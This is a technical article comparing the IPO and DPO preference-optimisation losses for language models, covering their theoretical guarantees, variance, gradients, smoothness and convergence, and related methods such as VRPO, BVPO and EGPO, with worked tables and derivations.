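Theorem 2 of Azar and colleagues shows that minimising the squared loss leads only to the optimal policy. It also assumes that μ and the reference policy can produce exactly the same answers. In the proof, each answer has an adjustable number, or logit, that determines its probability. The loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of these logits, flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to every logit. Moving in that direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so there is a single best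 policy and no other policy where training could get stuck.

Azar and colleagues also give a counterexample showing why the condition matters. The reference policy is uniform over three answers, while μ produces only A and B, each half the time. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but doesn't constrain the probability of C. The table shows this for τ = 1, assuming A always beats B and C would lose to both.

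| Policy | A | B | C | IPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 48.1% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 0 | 0.05 |
| A bad policy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 0 | 0.71 |

The bad policy gives the worst answer 90% of the time and is much further from the reference policy, but its loss is also zero.

Language models could satisfy the condition of Theorem 2 with unlimited data, because a model that samples its answers usually gives every possible answer some tiny probability. Real datasets violate the condition because they contain perhaps two answers per prompt, out of a practically endless number. Almost every possible answer is therefore in the same position as C in the training loss.

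The derivations of both DPO and IPO also assume that training can reach any policy. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF can lead to different policies when model size or a fixed number of training steps, for example, limits which policies are reachable. They expect similar effects for IPO, since it starts from the same kind of formula. Early stopping can protect a DPO model from overfitting, but because it limits training steps, it also weakens the argument that DPO solves the RLHF problem. IPO has less need of early stopping, but its optimum still describes a trained language model only approximately.

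### Ratios and the probabilities of single answers

Azar and colleagues write that IPO, unlike DPO, always regularises its solution towards the reference policy by controlling the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* disputes this, because the margin stays the same when both answers' probabilities change by the same factor. It concludes that when there are too few constraints, which is "almost always the case", the optimal policy is not unique and the penalty fails.

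The objection is correct about the loss. The KL divergence in IPO's original objective covers every answer the policy can give, while the training loss depends only on probability ratios between answers in the dataset. The two agree under the conditions of Theorem 2, which a finite dataset does not meet. IPO limits how far the policy can separate two compared answers, whereas DPO does not when the labels are unanimous. Neither loss directly limits how much probability moves to other answers.

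However, training starts from the reference policy, which helps keep the result close to it. If the policy in the three-answer example had a separate logit for each answer, gradient descent would never change the logit of C, and the final probabilities would be about 42%, 25% and 33%, close to the reference policy. But a language model uses the same parameters to determine the probabilities of all answers, so training on A and B can also make C more or less likely.

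In some DPO runs, the preferred answer itself becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this effect for a general family of losses that includes IPO. The analysis requires the loss to fall as the log-odds of the preferred answer rise from their starting value. IPO meets this condition because every margin starts at zero, below its target. IPO's squared error therefore does not rule out displacement.

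Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer an explanation for why the probabilities of both answers can fall. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is likely when the dataset has two answers per prompt, the optimal policy under this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. Their proof covers losses with DPO's logistic form. They do not extend it to IPO, although IPO also relies on differences between log-ratios.

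Falling probabilities are not always harmful. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which describes IPO as a way to bound the margin, reports that earlier work found displacement to be catastrophic only when the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. If it moves to a reworded version of the preferred answer, users may notice nothing. Wills and colleagues conclude more generally that a DPO policy can get every comparison right without producing better answers, because both answers can become less likely while their ratio improves.

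Developers can add a separate term to the loss to control the probabilities of individual answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes a term that raises the probability of answers from the data used to train the reference policy. Unlike the KL divergence in RLHF, this term does not require the model to generate new answers during training.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports results for a similar combination, DPO with an added term for continued fine-tuning on example answers. The implicit reward of the rejected answers fell to −14.2, while that of the preferred answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, so the preferred answers kept almost the same probability. The study did not test whether their probability would have fallen without the added term. Adding the same kind of term to the IPO loss would limit both the margin and the change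 in each preferred answer's probability.

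## What lower variance could mean, and what can be proved

Variance measures how much a quantity changes across repeats of a random step. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the quantity. Anyone who claims that IPO has lower variance than DPO needs to specify which quantity varies and which step is random. There are at least four possibilities.

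| Term | What varies | What changes between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Loss variance | The estimated loss of a fixed policy | The labels, or the order of the two answers |
| Margin variance | The margin that minimises the loss | The raters' labels |
| Gradient variance | The size and direction of one training update | The pairs in the batch |
| Run variance | The finished model's scores | The random seed of the whole run |

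Low variance alone does not make a method good. A method that ignored the labels and always returned the reference policy would have no margin variance or run variance, but it would be useless.

Gradient variance depends on how each loss responds to the margins that occur during training, and measuring run variance requires repeated experiments. Azar and colleagues repeated their small simulations with ten seeds and got confidence intervals so narrow that they are hard to see on the plots. Loss variance and margin variance can be calculated exactly in simple cases.

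### Averaging the two orderings of a pair

Azar and colleagues make only one explicit claim about variance, which is that using both orderings of each pair reduces the variance of the loss. They don't calculate the size of the reduction, but it follows from their formulas.

Let h be the margin of the preferred answer. As in the derivation of the IPO loss, the squared error is (h − 1/τ)² if that answer comes first and h² if it comes second. Suppose a developer chooses between the two orderings by tossing a coin. The derivative of the loss with respect to h, which determines how strongly training pushes the margin, is then either

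2(h − 1/τ) or 2h.

The derivatives for the two orderings average to 2(h − 1/(2τ)), and each differs from that average by 1/τ. Choosing the ordering by coin toss therefore adds a variance of 1/τ² to the derivative, and averaging over both orderings removes all of this added variance.

At τ = 0.1, for example, the target margin is 5 and the added variance is 100. The table shows the effect at the start of training and at the target.

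| Margin | Derivative, preferred answer first | Derivative, preferred answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 (target) | −10 | +10 | 0 |

With single orderings, training would keep pushing the margin up or down even after it had reached the target. The loss itself would give no warning of this, because both orderings have a loss of 25 at that point. (These figures leave out the factor of τ in the published formula. Including it makes the added variance 1 at every τ.)

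Many datasets always list the preferred answer first. Using only that ordering would involve no randomness, but it would change the target. Every label would be 1, so training would pull every margin towards 1/τ, which is the target IPO would have if τ were halved.

Subtracting ½ from every label also shows why the averaging works. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of h, so h averages zero over random orderings, and the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. The labels become ½ and −½, and both orderings then give the same squared error, (h − 1/(2τ))². Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate, which cancels noise by subtracting something with a known average.

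This comparison is between two ways of computing the IPO loss, so it doesn't give IPO an advantage over DPO. DPO's usual loss already accounts for both orderings. In the general DPO formula that Azar and colleagues give, a labelled pair contributes −log σ(τh) when the preferred answer comes first and nothing when it comes second. The usual loss includes that term for every pair, so there is no randomness from the ordering to average out.

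Comparing the loss variance of the two methods directly would actually favour DPO at common settings. Suppose that a fixed policy has a margin h for answer A over answer B, and a new rater labels the pair. Changing the label from A to B changes the IPO loss by 2h/τ and the DPO loss by τh. If a share p of raters prefers A, the variances are

- 4p(1 − p)h²/τ² for IPO, and
- p(1 − p)τ²h² for DPO.

IPO's variance is four times DPO's at τ = 1 and 40,000 times DPO's at τ = 0.1. Including the published factor of τ reduces the second ratio to 400. These ratios are weak evidence of which method is steadier, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes its variance but not the policy that minimises it. The margin that minimises the loss does not depend on such constants, so it is a better basis for comparison.

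### Labelling the same pair again

Suppose that n raters compare A and B, and each prefers A with probability p. Let p̂ be the share of the n labels that favour A. If training can give this pair any margin, the optimal margins have the same form as before, with p̂ in place of p:

- IPO: h = (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ)
- DPO: h = log(p̂/(1 − p̂))/τ

The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n. IPO's margin is a linear function of p̂ with slope 1/τ, so its variance is

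p(1 − p)/(nτ²).

DPO's margin has no finite variance, however large n is, because there is always some chance that all the labels agree, which makes p̂ 0 or 1 and the margin infinite. Azar and colleagues describe this case but don't calculate the variances. They note that even if 80% of raters prefer one answer, a few labels can easily be unanimous.

The table shows every possible result for p = 80%, three labels and τ = 1. The last two columns assume that A and B are the only answers and that the reference policy gives each 50%.

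| Labels for A | Chance | IPO margin | DPO margin | Probability of A, IPO | Probability of A, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | −0.50 | −∞ | 37.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 9.6% | −0.17 | −0.69 | 45.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.50 | +∞ | 62.2% | 100% |

DPO's solution is infinite 52% of the time. The chance of unanimous labels is 100% with the usual single label, and falls to about 11% with ten labels and 1% with twenty.

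Even an infinite margin corresponds to a probability of 0% or 100%. The standard deviation of the probability of A is about 23 percentage points for DPO and 6 for IPO. A larger τ would not help DPO when the labels are unanimous. At τ = 10, going from two of three labels for A to all three still moves A's probability from 52% to 100% under DPO, but only from 50.4% to 51.2% under IPO.

One of Azar and colleagues' simulations extends this to three answers, with one label for each pair. The labels form either a ranking or a cycle. When they formed a ranking, DPO gave the top answer all the probability at every τ. A cycle would leave both methods at the reference policy, because the three labels cancel out.

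Suppose raters repeatedly made new datasets by labelling each of the three pairs in the earlier example once, with preferences of 80%, 80% and 94%. About 75% of the datasets would rank A first, 16% would rank B first, 1% would rank C first and 8% would be cycles. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO would learn to always produce the top answer in a ranking and would change nothing in a cycle. IPO at τ = 1 would give the top answer a probability of about 45% in a ranking and each answer 33% in a cycle. Both methods would favour the same answer in each ranking, but when that answer was wrong, IPO would give it much less probability.

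### How much of the difference is scale

With more labels, unanimity becomes rare and the two methods look more alike. Take 100 labels, with p = 80% and τ = 1. IPO's margin has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.04. DPO's margin is about 1.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. (The DPO figures are approximate and ignore unanimous labels, which have a chance of about one in five billion here.)

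DPO's variance is about 39 times as large because, near p = 80%, a small change in p̂ changes the log-odds by 6.25 times as much, and 6.25² is about 39. The ratio of the variances does not depend on n or τ.

But DPO's margin is also much larger. Relative to the margin, the standard deviation is 13% for IPO and 18% for DPO. Dividing each variance by the squared margin reduces the 39-fold difference to a factor of 1.8. Raising DPO's τ to about 4.6 has the same effect, because it lowers DPO's margin to 0.30, the same as IPO's, and its standard deviation to 0.054, compared with 0.04 for IPO.

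The relative figure is the fairer comparison because either method can reduce its margin variance by using a larger τ. The table shows both figures for a large number of labels.

| Raters who prefer A | DPO variance ÷ IPO variance, same τ | The same, relative to the squared margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 39 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 123 | 4.1 |
| 99% | about 10,000 | 116 |

When raters are fairly divided, almost all of IPO's advantage comes from the smaller scale of its margins. When they nearly agree, the advantage is real, because the log-odds become very steep. The last row requires thousands of labels, because with only 100 there is a 37% chance that all of them favour A.

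The two margins for a single pair have the same sign, however many labels and raters there are. Both are positive if most labels favour A and negative if most favour B. With three labels and p = 80%, both methods favour the wrong answer 10.4% of the time.

In fact, anyone who knows DPO's margin for the pair can calculate IPO's:

IPO margin = tanh(τ · DPO margin/2)/(2τ).

Because tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, IPO compresses large margins without drawing extra information from the labels. This compression makes large margins less sensitive to the labels but also makes strong preferences harder to tell apart.

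### The price in bias

Bias is the difference between a method's average result and its target, so whether IPO's margins are biased depends on the target chosen. For a single pair, IPO is correct on average if the target is the win-rate objective. If the target is the raters' log-odds, as in DPO, IPO's margins are usually too small.

With p = 80% and τ = 1, the log-odds are 1.39 and IPO's average margin is 0.30. As an estimate of the log-odds, IPO's margin therefore has a bias of 1.09, which remains no matter how many raters label the pair. With 100 labels, the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is 1.18 for IPO and about 0.06 for DPO. DPO thus estimates the log-odds much more accurately, despite its higher variance.

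Lowering IPO's τ to about 0.22 would remove the bias at p = 80%, but the margin at p = 99% would be 2.3, compared with 4.6 for DPO at τ = 1. No single τ makes IPO match the log-odds at every level of agreement. This is deliberate, but it means part of the lower variance comes from estimating a different quantity than DPO does.

Accepting some bias can also make DPO more stable. Statisticians often add half a vote to each side before calculating log-odds, so that the result stays finite. With three labels, this is equivalent to training DPO on labels that give the chosen answer a probability of 87.5% instead of 100%. At τ = 1 and p = 80%, DPO's margin then has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.91, or 80% of the mean. IPO's margin has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.23, or 77% of the mean. In this example, softer labels remove almost all of the difference in standard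 deviation relative to the mean.

A new dataset could also contain different pairs of answers, not just new labels for the same pairs. DPO can then vary less than IPO, because IPO's optimal margin for a pair can depend on which other pairs are in the dataset, while DPO's does not if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

All these calculations treat each pair's margin as freely adjustable, but in a language model, training on one pair also changes the margins of others. In the intermediate case where the margins are linear functions of the model's parameters, IPO becomes ordinary least-squares regression and DPO becomes logistic regression.

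Logistic regression has no finite solution if some choice of parameters gives every labelled winner a positive margin, which is easy when a model has many more parameters than there are labels. Least-squares margins remain finite, but they can still change a lot between sets of labels if few pairs determine a parameter.

A real DPO run also ends after a limited number of steps, so its margins are finite. Their variance depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and the formulas above no longer give its size. The formulas prove only that IPO's exact solution is less sensitive to repeated labels on one pair, not that a language model trained with IPO will vary less.

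### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

IPO's lower margin variance results from a loss designed to prevent overfitting. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), which aims to reduce variance directly. VRPO adds a correction to an existing preference loss, using a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer.

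Training works as follows:

1. The developers train the second model, called the auxiliary model, on the same preference labels.
2. For each labelled pair, they compute the usual loss with the rater's label. They then subtract the average loss that the auxiliary model's predictions would give for that pair.
3. They sample new answers from the reference policy and add the average loss that the auxiliary model's predictions give for these.

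Suppose the auxiliary model gives A an 80% chance of beating B. Let D be the loss with A as the winner minus the loss with B as the winner. If the rater chooses A, step 2 leaves 0.2D. If the rater chooses B, it leaves −0.8D. When the prediction is right, raters choose A 80% of the time, so these amounts average to zero. Most of the training signal then comes from the new answers in step 3, and the human labels correct the auxiliary model's mistakes.

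The correction is a more elaborate control variate. If the reference policy produced the answers in the dataset, the terms in steps 2 and 3 have the same average, so adding one and subtracting the other introduces no bias. Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the estimated parameters in large samples if the auxiliary model becomes accurate enough.

Their proof divides the variance of the loss gradient into three parts, which come from the choice of prompts, the answers sampled for each prompt and the raters' labels. With an accurate auxiliary model, VRPO removes the part that comes from the answers but none of the part that comes from the labels. IPO's bounded margins limit the effect of the labels, so the two methods address different kinds of noise.

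The size of the gain also depends on how many new answers developers sample. The theory uses an average over all possible pairs of answers, which Ye and colleagues approximate by sampling a pair for each prompt. If a developer sampled only one new pair per prompt and kept it throughout training, the theoretical gain would disappear because, by the same calculation as in the proof, that pair would add as much variance as step 2 removes. Averaging over ten new pairs per prompt would add only a tenth as much.

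Even with unlimited sampling, VRPO has no advantage in large samples if the preference model and the reward model are both correct. DPO's predicted probability then matches the raters' preferences for every pair, so the average gradient of the loss with respect to each margin is zero at the optimum, and it doesn't matter which answers the collectors sampled. IPO lacks this property with three or more answers, because its margins match differences in win rates rather than the average label for each pair. The same correction could therefore reduce IPO's variance even where the Bradley–Terry model holds.

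The same paper also gives a result about bias. When the preference and reward models are correct, VRPO still finds the right parameters with unlimited data if only one of the reference policy and the auxiliary model is wrong, but it may not if both are. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

To test VRPO, Ye and colleagues first trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They generated the preference labels from a sentiment classifier using the Bradley–Terry model, so they knew the true reward of every answer, which could be at most 1. VRPO reached a reward of about 0.95 when both the auxiliary model and the reference policy were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was wrong, and less than 0.8 when both were wrong.

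VRPO also obtained higher rewards than DPO, although the theory predicts no difference when the model is correct. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO's implicit reward did not fit the true reward, and they show that DPO's predicted preferences were far from the true ones. This is consistent with their theory, but the experiment compares rewards and does not isolate the effect of variance.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains real conversations with human preference labels. GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to IPO's in 75–81% of cases and to DPO's in 78–81%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed when generating answers.

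The next table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers a wider range of instructions. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a method's answer to the answer from the model before preference training. DPO-hinge replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin is large enough.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
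| VRPO | 93.79% |
| DPO | 84.09% |
| DPO-hinge | 79.50% |
| IPO | 78.88% |

Ye and colleagues used the hinge loss for VRPO here to prevent very large gradients. The hinge loss alone does not explain the improvement, since VRPO also beat DPO-hinge in more than 80% of direct comparisons. The variance theorem assumes a smooth loss, but the hinge loss has a corner, so the theorem does not strictly cover this experiment.

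IPO's low score illustrates that a less variable margin need not lead to better answers. But it is weak evidence against IPO in general, because Ye and colleagues mostly used default settings and did not tune each method, and a default τ could easily suit one method better than another.

VRPO's advantage was smaller on a third task, summarising Reddit posts. The researchers used a public model as the reference policy, but a somewhat different model had produced the answers in the dataset, so steps 2 and 3 no longer cancelled on average. VRPO still won more than half of its comparisons with DPO. In all three tasks, it needed an additional model and newly generated answers, which DPO and IPO do not.

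### Variance from reasoning traces

Models that work through a problem in a long written reasoning trace before they answer have an additional source of noise. Many different traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum, and developers usually rely on a single sampled trace.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* that this makes DPO's gradients too variable for such models. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that determines the next training update. They measure its variance as the average squared distance between the gradient and its mean, which is gradient variance as defined above.

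Their method, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), takes a weighted average of two DPO gradients. The first comes from answers with sampled reasoning traces. The second comes from answers given with reasoning switched off, so it does not vary with the choice of trace. If the first gradient has weight α and the second 1 − α, the combined gradient's variance due to trace sampling is α² times the first gradient's. Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their experiments, which cuts this variance by 75%.

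The second gradient is again biased, because it ignores the reasoning that the model will normally use. Zhu and colleagues derive the α that minimises the mean squared error and prove that the best mixture is at least as accurate as either gradient alone. The proof does not cover every α. As an example, the table shows the errors for a gradient with a single component when the first gradient has no bias and a variance of 1, and the second has a bias of 0.5 and no variance.

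| Weight α on the gradient with traces | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.2 (best) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An equal mixture is much better than the noisy gradient here, but slightly worse than the biased one. Finding the best weight requires knowing both biases, which depend on the true gradient, and nobody can compute that. A fixed weight of 0.5 is a practical choice, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee.

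Zhu and colleagues tested BVPO on three DeepSeek reasoning models, comparing it with DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy) but not with IPO. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate with reasoning switched on, measured against GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows how much more a response's log-probability varied between samples with reasoning than without it.

| Model | Before training | DPO | BVPO | Variance ratio |
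|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 18.3% | 26.1% | 10.17 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 3.68 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 48.9% | 50.6% | 1.23 |

BVPO's advantage over DPO was largest for the model whose log-probabilities varied most and smallest for the one whose log-probabilities varied least. One would expect this if trace noise were the problem, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. BVPO also trained on pairs of answers without reasoning, which could account for some of the gain.

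The variance ratios are indirect evidence too. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses per question and measured how much the responses' log-probabilities and lengths varied. They did not measure the variance of the gradient, so the 75% reduction in trace noise comes from the theorem, not from observations during training.

BVPO did not damage the models' mathematical ability. Although the training prompts were general, R1-Qwen-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.5 before preference training to 61.0 with DPO and 62.3 with BVPO. The other two models also scored slightly higher with BVPO than with DPO.

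IPO would still be affected by noise from reasoning traces, because its margin uses the same answer probabilities as DPO's. Averaging the two orderings of a pair would not reduce this noise, since both contain the same sampled traces. A developer could reduce it by mixing two IPO gradients as BVPO mixes two DPO gradients, which would multiply the variance due to trace sampling by α², as in BVPO.

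## Gradients, smoothness and speed of convergence

Because the DPO and IPO losses depend on a preference pair only through its margin h, their gradients share one form. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, write both of them as

coefficient × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)),

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The difference in brackets is the gradient of the margin itself, which is the same for both methods. The coefficient is the derivative of the loss with respect to h:

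- DPO: −τσ(−τh)
- IPO: 2(h − 1/(2τ))

A negative coefficient makes training raise the margin, and a positive one makes training lower it.

### How the coefficients change during training

Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the coefficient is −τ/2 for every pair in DPO and −1/τ for every pair in IPO. On any batch, the first IPO gradient is therefore the first DPO gradient multiplied by 2/τ², which is 200 at τ = 0.1. This constant scales the mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the two first gradients are equally noisy relative to their size.

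They differ once the margins move. The table shows how strongly each method raises the margin at τ = 0.1, as a multiple of its strength at the start. Negative numbers mean that training lowers the margin.

| Margin h | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.46 | 3 |
| 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (IPO's target) | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −9 |

DPO's coefficient never exceeds τ in size, which is twice its starting value, and it shrinks as the margin grows. IPO's coefficient changes sign at the target and is unbounded in both directions.

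*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gets the comparison backwards when it says that IPO gives a mislabelled pair "bounded influence". If the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse and the margin is −50, the IPO gradient for that pair is 11 times its starting size, while DPO's has not quite doubled. IPO limits the target margin for each pair, but not the size of the gradient that pushes the margin towards that target.

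Tajwar and colleagues also class DPO and IPO as methods with a "negative gradient", which explicitly push down the probability of rejected answers. IPO does this only below the target, and above it the update favours the rejected answer.

### Gradient variance

Random labels cause the same gradient noise in DPO and IPO, relative to each method's starting coefficient. For a fixed policy and pair, flipping the label changes the derivative with respect to h by τ in DPO and by 2/τ in IPO, whatever the margin. Both changes are twice the starting coefficient. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the choice of rater causes a standard deviation of 0.8 times the starting coefficient in both methods, at every stage of training.

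Any difference in relative gradient variance must therefore come from how the margins vary between pairs. If the gradients of the margins all have the same length but point in unrelated directions, the variance of the gradient for a randomly chosen pair is roughly proportional to the average squared coefficient. The next table gives that average for three sets of margins at τ = 0.1, again relative to the start.

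| Margins of three pairs | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10, 5, 20 | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

IPO's gradients vary much less than DPO's when every pair is close to its target, but much more when the margins are widely spread. Which case applies depends on whether the model can fit all the pairs at once. A large model trained for several epochs on the same consistent data may bring every pair close to its target. No policy can do this if some pairs have contradictory labels, because the targets for a pair's two opposite labels are 1/τ apart.

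Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use "preference variance" for how much a model's preference probabilities differ between pairs of answers to one prompt. This is not the variance that IPO is claimed to reduce. They prove that a prompt with low preference variance can produce only a small DPO gradient. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole UltraFeedback dataset. High variance of this kind is useful, and the result does not favour IPO or DPO.

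### Smoothness

In optimisation theory, a function is smooth with constant L if moving a distance d changes its slope by at most L times d. A smaller L means a smoother function. For a function of one variable, this means the curvature, or second derivative, never exceeds L in size.

The IPO loss has a curvature of 2 at every margin. The curvature of the DPO loss is τ²σ(τh)σ(−τh), which is largest at h = 0, where it equals τ²/4. At τ = 0.1 this maximum is 0.0025, so DPO is 800 times smoother by this definition. Most of that gap comes from the different scales of the two losses. Dividing each constant by the size of the starting coefficient gives 2τ for IPO and τ/2 for DPO, so DPO is still four times smoother at the same τ.

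Smoothness matters because it limits the learning rate. For a single pair, let η be the learning rate times the squared length of the margin's gradient, and assume this length stays constant. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the difference between IPO's margin and its target by 1 − 2η. If η is 1.5, every step moves the margin to the other side of the target and twice as far away. DPO cannot diverge in this way on a pair with a single label, because too large a step only moves the margin to where the gradient is tiny.

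IPO's loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below a fixed positive number, whereas the curvature of DPO's loss approaches zero as the margin grows. Strong convexity allows IPO to converge quickly, and people who call IPO smooth may mean this property rather than smoothness.

### How fast a single margin converges

Training converges if the quantities it adjusts settle at fixed values. Convergence is exponential if the remaining error shrinks by the same fraction at each step, as in 0.9^T after T steps. Optimisation researchers usually call this "linear" convergence. An error that shrinks like 1/T falls much more slowly.

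The simplest case is one pair with one label under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the margin's gradient has a constant length of 1, the margin changes at a rate equal to minus the coefficient. Solving that equation for IPO, with a margin of zero at time 0, gives

h(t) = (1 − e^(−2t))/(2τ).

The distance from the target shrinks exponentially. For DPO, the solution satisfies

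τh + e^(τh) = 1 + τ²t.

When t is large, the exponential term dominates and h is approximately log(τ²t)/τ. The margin therefore grows like log(t)/τ and never stops.

The table compares IPO and DPO at τ = 0.1, with time rescaled so that both margins start at the same speed. One unit is the time either margin would take to reach 5 if it kept its starting speed.

| Time | IPO margin | DPO margin | DPO's predicted chance that the preferred answer wins |
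|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 61% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 90% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 45.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 69.0 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 92.1 | 99.99% |

DPO moves the margin faster than IPO. It passes a margin of 5 after about 1.15 units, whereas IPO needs 4.6 units to get within 1% of that value. IPO "converges faster" in the sense that it reaches its own endpoint sooner, but this does not mean that it learns the preference in fewer steps.

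DPO also converges exponentially if the labels for a pair disagree, because its best margin is then finite. In the same units, the time to halve a small remaining error is 0.7 for IPO at any level of agreement. For DPO it grows as raters approach unanimity, from 4.3 when 80% of labels favour one answer to 70 when 99% do.

### From a table of answers to a neural network

These calculations extend to many answers if the policy is a table with a separate logit for each answer. The margin is then a difference between two logits plus a constant, so the IPO loss is quadratic in the logits, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges exponentially from any starting point. The proof of Azar and colleagues' Theorem 2 also relies on the loss being quadratic.

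Convergence speed depends on the data because the curvature associated with an answer is roughly proportional to how often that answer appears in comparisons. If some answers are 100 times as common as others, the step size has to be small enough for the common ones, and the rare ones take roughly 100 times as many steps to converge.

DPO's loss is also convex in the logits, though not quadratic. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, in the same setting, DPO converges exponentially when it compares uniformly sampled answers. With two mixed sampling methods, convergence is quadratic: each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.1 would become 0.01 and then 0.0001. The choice of sampler can thus change the speed of convergence more than replacing DPO's loss with IPO's.

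More recent work gives a convergence rate for an online method built on IPO gradients. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, subject to the usual KL penalty. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium. Each round has two steps:

1. The logits move a fixed fraction of the way towards the best reply to the current policy. This gives a trial policy.
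2. Starting again from the current policy, the logits move the same fraction of the way towards the best reply to the trial policy.

The fraction is ητ, where η is the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T. If ητ is 0.1, about 44 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold. Random noise in the updates does not change this rate, but it leaves a permanent error in the final policy of the order of v/(ητ²), where v measures the variance of the noise.

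That theorem also assumes a table of answers, and the accompanying comparison of convergence rates does not include DPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that moving from tables to neural networks inevitably creates mismatches between theory and practice, and they designed their method to reduce one of them. Many earlier methods require solving a complete optimisation problem in every round. Developers can only approximate the solution with a few gradient steps, and the errors accumulate. The IPO form of the update needs only single gradient steps.

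The guarantee for IPO fails in a neural network because the margin is no longer a linear function of the parameters. The curvature of the loss is then the sum of two terms. The first is the curvature with respect to h times the squared gradient of the margin, and the second is the coefficient times the curvature of the margin, which can be positive or negative. A network can therefore have several solutions, flat regions and directions in which the loss curves downwards. IPO's coefficient has no upper limit, so neither does the second term, and the constant of 2 no longer describes how smooth the loss is. A network could still behave almost linearly if training changes its parameters very little, but nobody has proved a convergence rate for training a full language model with IPO.

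Measurements of training time do not settle the matter either. Tajwar and colleagues report how long several methods took to converge, but they give one combined figure for DPO and IPO. In a synthetic task that rewarded short answers, the combined group needed 1.3 hours with a fixed dataset and 0.4 hours when the model generated new answers during training. In a second task, where the best policy was far from the reference policy, training on the fixed dataset converged faster, in 0.12 hours compared with 0.4, but reached a worse solution. Its answers had an average length of 11.8, while training on new answers reached the best possible length of zero.

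### A family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) places DPO and IPO in a larger family of methods, each of which applies a standard convex loss for binary classification to the scaled margin. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO uses the squared loss. Other members use the hinge loss or the exponential loss that underlies AdaBoost, an older classification method.

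For small margins, a smooth function is close to a quadratic, so Tang and colleagues conclude that all the smooth members resemble IPO early in training. In the notation used here, the DPO loss near h = 0 is approximately

log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8.

This quadratic has its minimum at h = 2/τ, so a DPO run with τ = 0.1 starts like an IPO run with τ = 0.025, whose target margin is 20. The approximation is good up to a margin of about 10, where DPO's coefficient is 54% of its starting value and the matching IPO coefficient is 50%. If margins stay within that range during a short training run, choosing between the two losses is little more than choosing τ.

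When the margin is already large, the logistic and exponential losses keep raising it with a vanishing gradient, the squared loss pushes it back down, and the hinge loss leaves it unchanged. Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to need a larger τ for the same amount of regularisation. They add that it behaves reasonably well in practice, since real preferences are almost never unanimous.

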